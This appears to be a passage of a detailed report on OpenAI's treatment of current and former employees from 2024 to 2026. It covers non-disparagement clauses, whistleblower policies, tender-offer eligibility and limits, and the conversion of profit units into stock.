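Five U.S. senators (2024), led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman on 22 July. They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to commit to removing any other term that could punish people for raising concerns, such as exclusion from tender offers.

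Kwon replied on 31 July. According to Warren and Trahan's (2024) summary of his letter, OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees, informed them in May, and sent a follow-up message and updated the relevant documents in July. On the other penalties, Kwon repeated that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not, whatever people had signed. He did not give the commitment on tender offers that the senators had asked for.

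"Voided" is stronger than "does not intend to enforce", because a void term has no legal effect. Altman used the same word in a post on 1 August, writing that OpenAI had also voided provisions that gave it "the right (although it was never used) to cancel vested equity", according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). These statements improve a former employee's position considerably, because if OpenAI tried to enforce the old terms, it would have to explain why it had told senators that they no longer existed.

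The May notice kept mutual non-disparagement agreements in force, but in August OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees". OpenAI may have dropped the exception by then, or Bourgeois may have left it out for brevity. Someone with a mutual agreement would want to check whether it still applies before relying on her statement.

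Altman did not list the provisions he meant. OpenAI's power over vested units came from the company agreement, paragraph 11 of the release and, apparently, the individual grant agreements. An outsider would need the revised versions of all three to check that OpenAI no longer had this power.

Several members of Congress asked for documents like these. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote on 1 August that his staff had spoken to OpenAI twice in July to request records. He asked whether the company had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of any new agreements. His office told the Washington Post, in the story the Press Herald carried, that OpenAI had not yet provided the documents.

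A week later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan requested the May notice, the July follow-up and the updated documents. They also asked whether OpenAI's employee handbook, which allowed reports to government agencies, or an employee's contract would prevail if the two conflicted. The question mattered because paragraph 19 of the General Release replaced earlier agreements and understandings on the same subject, so a departing employee might have signed away a protection in the handbook.

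Warren and Trahan set a deadline of 22 August. OpenAI may have answered them or Grassley privately, but the revised agreements do not appear to have become public.

### The policy on raising concerns

In October 2024, OpenAI published a three-page policy for employees who want to report a problem (OpenAI, 2024). The policy prohibited retaliation against people who raised concerns in good faith and left them free to contact regulators. It did not mention non-disparagement or equity.

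In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) replaced the policy with a 13-page version. Staff may now report concerns to outside authorities, including regulators and Congress, without telling the company first. Retaliation includes "any adverse action" against someone for using their rights under the policy, a phrase broad enough to cover excluding an employee from a share sale.

The policy gives much less protection to people who have left. Its general rules apply to employees, contractors and others providing services to OpenAI, and former employees appear only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires their protection. An engineer in San Francisco who resigned last year could still report a crime to the authorities under ordinary law, but could not rely on this policy if OpenAI then refused to let them sell their stock.

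The policy also does not protect public criticism in general. A blog post is not a report to an outside authority, and the policy lists "media leaks" of confidential information as misconduct. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that confidentiality agreements still prohibited current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The confidentiality duty that the May 2024 notice left in place therefore still applies.

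The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, had sent OpenAI a critique of the first policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged that the new policy fully or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. However, it found no binding language that would let employees enforce the ban on retaliation beyond their existing legal rights. It advised anyone considering reporting a serious problem to see an independent lawyer first and to check their equity agreements for clawback terms.

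### Exit terms since 2024

Little public evidence shows what OpenAI now asks people to sign when they leave. In July 2024 its spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company had changed its departure process "to remove nondisparagement terms", as Press Herald reported. No later exit agreement seems to have leaked, and nobody appears to have reported a new threat to vested equity.

That is mildly reassuring, since journalists have watched OpenAI closely since 2024 and a new threat would be a big story. But OpenAI publicly promised only to remove non-disparagement clauses and did not mention the clause that kept the terms of the release secret. If the newer documents still contain that clause, people who have left since then may be free to criticise OpenAI but unable to show anyone what they signed.

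## Who was allowed to sell units, and when

OpenAI promised in May 2024 not to cancel anyone's vested units, but it still decided who could sell them. Until that June, it generally set lower sale limits and later sale dates for former employees than for current staff, and it excluded people who had joined competitors from its tender offers. It then promised to treat former and current employees nearly equally, and former employees took part in the large sales that followed. By 2026, the clearest complaint about access to sales came from someone who had left after eight months.

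### Three groups of sellers

CNBC obtained an internal document from June 2024, "Overview and Recap of OpenAI's Tender Process", in which OpenAI explained its rules. The company had held three rounds since 2021 and told staff it would try to hold one roughly every year, if its finances and the market allowed.

| Seller | How they sold | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|
| Current employee | In a tender offer | $10 million in at least two rounds |
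| Former employee | Typically months after current staff | $2 million in at least two rounds |
| Former employee at a competitor | Directly to OpenAI or an investor it had approved | Not public |

The lower limit mattered most to people with large holdings. A current employee with $8 million in vested units could sell them all in one round, while a former employee with the same units would have needed four. At one round a year, the former employee would have waited about three years longer for the last of the money. The engineer with $1.25 million was below both limits and would have had to wait only a few months.

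OpenAI wrote that it separated current and former employees to avoid delaying the sale for current staff. It also wanted to know how much current staff would sell before it agreed terms for people who had left. In practice, this put former employees second in line for the investors' money. A company has an ordinary business reason to do that, because share sales help it keep its staff and former employees have already left.

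Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps technology workers sell private stock, told CNBC that companies have a lot of freedom here if their contracts allow it. But he thought treating people as opponents once they left was bad for morale, because every employee eventually leaves.

On 10 June, a spokesperson told CNBC that OpenAI had offered all "eligible" current and former employees the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". This could be true even though competitors' staff could not join the tender offers, because of the separate channel.

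If the statement was accurate, OpenAI had also never carried out its threat to exclude people who refused to sign the release. But the word "eligible" leaves some doubt, because the exit documents CNBC saw required sellers to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". The company could have declared someone ineligible and still made the same statement.

### Former employees at competitors

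OpenAI said it used the separate channel to protect sensitive information. It wrote that the law required it to share certain information with every buyer and seller in a tender offer. In earlier rounds, that had included detailed financial data and specifics of deals it was still negotiating with Microsoft.

This is a reasonable concern, since few companies would want to send their accounts to a competitor's staff. But it doesn't explain everything, because a former employee with no new job could receive the same information and join a competitor the following week. Sellers using the channel also presumably had to decide whether to accept a price without the data that other sellers received. When OpenAI was the buyer, it would have known far more about the value of the units than they did.

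Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from alone. He said private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over how they buy back equity. Two other lawyers, who spoke to CNBC anonymously, were more critical. One saw a "plausible argument" for a lawsuit over the treatment of people who had joined competitors, and the other called it "undue pressure".

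They were concerned that OpenAI was penalising people for joining a competitor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, had voted in April 2024 to ban most non-compete agreements, including terms that penalise a worker for joining a competitor. A federal judge in Texas struck down the ban in August 2024, about two weeks before it was due to take effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025.

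California has a much older ban, Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, which voids most contracts that stop people from doing lawful work. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the state's highest court used it to strike down a pension rule that ended a retired employee's payments because he had joined a competitor.

OpenAI's rule was milder because people kept their units and could sell them through a separate channel. A former employee challenging the rule would have had to show that this channel was significantly worse, perhaps because it had a lower sales limit or a longer wait. If Delaware law applied, they would also have had to contend with its courts' willingness to enforce agreements that cost people money for competing. Nobody seems to have brought such a case, and OpenAI dropped the separate channel within two weeks of CNBC's report.

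### The June 2024 change

In late May, a former employee emailed OpenAI to ask whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers "under any circumstances" and whether it would ever force people to sell their units at fair market value. He had received no reply when CNBC published its report on 11 June.

The following week OpenAI posted new rules in the software it used to manage staff equity. CNBC reported four main points:

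- Current and former employees and advisers would have the same sales limit.
- Former employees at competitors could join tender offers on the same terms as other former employees.
- OpenAI would not enforce any provision that forced people to sell at fair market value, and would revise its documents to match.
- If a round was oversubscribed, current staff would sell first.

In the third point, OpenAI answered the former employee's question about forced sales and gave up its power under section 7.8(g) of the company agreement. This also removed the fear that OpenAI would buy back units for $0, which the company said it had never done.

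His question about exclusion was only partly answered. OpenAI promised "all sellers" the same limit, but someone it kept out of a tender offer would not be a seller. The parts of the new rules that CNBC quoted did not remove the manager's power under section 7.9 to choose who took part, or rule out excluding a critic. The rules were also a company policy, which is usually easier to change than a contract.

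A round is oversubscribed when people want to sell more than investors have agreed to buy. OpenAI chose to give current staff priority rather than cut everyone's sale by the same percentage. Former employees could therefore sell much less than current staff, even with the same limit.

### SoftBank's purchases

The SoftBank purchase of December 2024 was the first large test of the new rules. Every eligible person could offer up to $10 million, as OpenAI had promised. But Goldman reported that eligible current employees were guaranteed to be able to sell that much, while former employees were guaranteed to be able to sell only $2 million, which had been their maximum under the old rules.

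OpenAI told eligible holders that together they had $2 billion of stock to sell, and SoftBank had agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion. If everyone had offered all their eligible stock, the $400 million left unsold would all have belonged to former employees. If former employees had held $600 million of the total, they would have sold $200 million, a third of what they offered, while current staff sold all of theirs. Under an equal cut, everyone would have sold 80%.

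That worst case may not have happened. Sharecast News (2025) later put the deal at $1.5 billion. If that was the final amount, SoftBank bought slightly less than it was willing to, and OpenAI had no need to reduce the amount anyone could sell. But the figure may have been an early estimate.

At SoftBank's price of $210 per unit, the guaranteed $2 million covered about 9,500 units. A former employee with fewer eligible units than that could have sold all of them, even if limited to the guaranteed amount.

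OpenAI also seems to have actually changed the rule for competitors' staff. Goldman noted that three Anthropic leaders who had left OpenAI in 2021, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, appeared to qualify. The rules therefore probably allowed such sales, but this does not show that anyone made one, and Anthropic would not say whether any of its employees were taking part.

SoftBank also bought equity outside this round. *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares* (Mascarenhas) reported a purchase of about $240 million from "a small group" of current and former employees, apparently in early 2025. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported that by August of that year SoftBank had closed a further $1 billion purchase, which valued OpenAI at $300 billion. How OpenAI chose the sellers in either deal is not public. OpenAI's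 June 2024 promises were about tender offers, so the company could have argued that they did not apply to smaller private deals.

### The $6.6 billion sale of October 2025

Current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion. The buyers included Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer, T. Rowe Price and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk’s SpaceX* (2025).

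OpenAI had tripled the limit to $30 million per person at investors' request. More than 600 people sold, and about 75 of them sold the maximum, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Those 75 would have received about $2.25 billion, roughly a third of the total. No report mentions a lower limit for former employees, though none gives the number of sellers who had left the company.

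The priority for current staff probably made no difference this time. OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, but people sold only about two-thirds of that, Sharecast News reported. Buyers reportedly wanted about $4 billion more than they could get, according to National Law Review. Since investors wanted to buy more than people were selling, OpenAI had no reason to limit former employees' sales. The sale is good evidence that OpenAI let many people sell, but it doesn't show how former employees would fare if investors wanted to buy less than people wanted to sell.

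Sellers also had to meet a two-year rule, but the reports differ on what it required. In August, Clark reported that sellers needed to have worked at OpenAI for at least two years. The Decoder says they needed to have held their shares for at least two years, which is closer to the rule Goldman described in 2024.

The difference matters a great deal to people who left early. Suppose a researcher joined in January 2022, received units that month and left after 18 months. They could have sold those units in October 2025 under a holding rule, but could never have joined a tender offer under a service rule. A current employee with 18 months of service can qualify by staying another six months, so a service rule can treat former employees worse even if its wording is the same for everyone.

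### Donations to charity

In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI let current staff donate vested units to charity, which brings tax advantages. Messages CNBC saw in 2024 said future rounds would probably be for "active employees only". As of June 2024, OpenAI had not said whether former employees could donate equity.

OpenAI opened a donation round to current and former employees in November 2025, Field reported in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. Staff had expected one soon after the tender offer in early 2024, but OpenAI put it on hold indefinitely. A source told Field that the round came about 18 months late.

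The timing made the option to donate units less useful to some people. OpenAI's email strongly recommended consulting a tax or financial adviser, but the company gave them less time to decide than the 20 business days that US rules require for a tender offer. The source said some people had fewer units left to donate because they got so little notice. For instance, someone who planned to donate 1,000 units might have given up waiting and sold them in October.

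OpenAI treated former employees better in the new round than the 2024 messages had suggested it would. But they still depended on its schedule, since they could not give their equity away without its consent.

### The conversion of units into stock

OpenAI ended its system of profit participation units when it restructured on 28 October 2025. The restructuring converted existing units into common stock, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide for OpenAI staff by the wealth adviser Aspiriant. In January 2026 OpenAI began granting restricted stock units instead, National Law Review reports.

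The conversion also removed the cap on profits, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. That was potentially valuable for long-serving employees.

Holders sold at about $430 per unit in the October tender offer. A month later, the fair market value was about $483. Field's source thought part of the rise came from the restructuring, because OpenAI no longer owed the nonprofit as much of its possible future profits. Someone who sold 1,000 units in October would have missed a gain of about $53,000.

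National Law Review reports that current and former employees received about 26% of the new company. That stake was worth $130 billion at the October valuation, and the $6.6 billion sale equalled about 5% of it. Staff therefore still had most of their OpenAI wealth in stock they could not freely sell.

It is less clear what happened to the old clauses. The Aestas, LLC agreement included the power to cancel units if the holder had not signed a release, the power to force a sale, and the manager's control over tender offers. Someone who now owns stock in OpenAI Group directly should no longer be subject to that agreement. But a corporation can put similar terms in its grant contracts or in an agreement with its stockholders, and OpenAI does not appear to have published either.

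The California Attorney General (2025) reviewed the restructuring and set out the state's conditions in a memorandum with OpenAI. The memorandum covers the nonprofit's control, safety oversight and charitable assets, but not employees' equity, share sales or exit terms, so the state's decision not to object provides no assurance about the old clauses.

At least one restriction seems to have survived the restructuring. OpenAI's July 2025 warning against transfers without its consent predates the restructuring and was still on its website in June 2026. National Law Review predicts disputes over how OpenAI converted the units of people who left around the time of the restructuring, but cites no actual case.

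### Do sellers have to promise silence?

No public document shows that OpenAI requires sellers to promise not to criticise it, but the sale agreements for these rounds are not public, so outsiders cannot rule it out. Sellers in a tender offer have to sign an agreement, and companies sometimes include a release of claims in it. That release could contain other promises, as OpenAI's General Release did.

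Hundreds of people sold in October 2025 and none seems to have reported such a condition, which is the best evidence that there wasn't one. After the events of 2024, a demand for silence would have been a major story, and some sellers would probably have told a journalist or refused to sell. This evidence is weaker if the sale agreement was itself confidential, because secrecy had kept the exit terms out of the news for years.

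There is also no public report that OpenAI has kept a critic out of a sale. In April 2025 Todor Markov, who had much of his savings in OpenAI equity, accused Altman of lying. He does not appear to have said whether he sold in the October round or was excluded from it. A statement from a well-known critic who had taken part would be much stronger evidence that OpenAI lets critics sell than the lack of reported exclusions.

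### Selling in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion. CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the company used no outside investors this time.

Buying the units itself gave OpenAI a more direct interest in the rules. SoftBank paid for the units it bought from former employees, but when OpenAI is the buyer, every sale uses its own cash, so it has a financial reason to keep the limits low or the eligibility rules strict. It still let former employees take part in this round, but the round's limits and eligibility rules are not public.

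Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he could not sell any of his shares until OpenAI had gone public and a lock-up had ended. A lock-up is a period after a stock-market listing, often about six months, in which staff and early investors may not sell. Ho said he held about $700,000 in shares, a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He advised his former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they were eligible, because he thought AI companies were overvalued.

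Ho did not say that OpenAI was punishing him for anything he had signed or said, and a two-year rule would explain his situation. He expected to wait for a stock-market listing rather than sell in a later tender offer, which fits a rule based on length of service. It would also fit a rule based on how long he had held his units, if he expected OpenAI to go public before the two years were up.

A change in vesting probably put more people in this position. OpenAI used to make new staff wait a year before any equity vested. It cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was ending the wait altogether, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Under the one-year wait, someone who left after eight months would have had no vested equity. Now they can leave with hundreds of thousands of dollars in stock, but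 may have no way to sell it for years.

A stock-market listing would end most of OpenAI's control over sales, because after the lock-up people could sell to anyone through a broker. The Information reported that the 2025 restructuring made a listing possible. OpenAI confidentially filed for one in June 2026, but later that month the New York Times reported that the company was considering a delay because technology stocks had become volatile.
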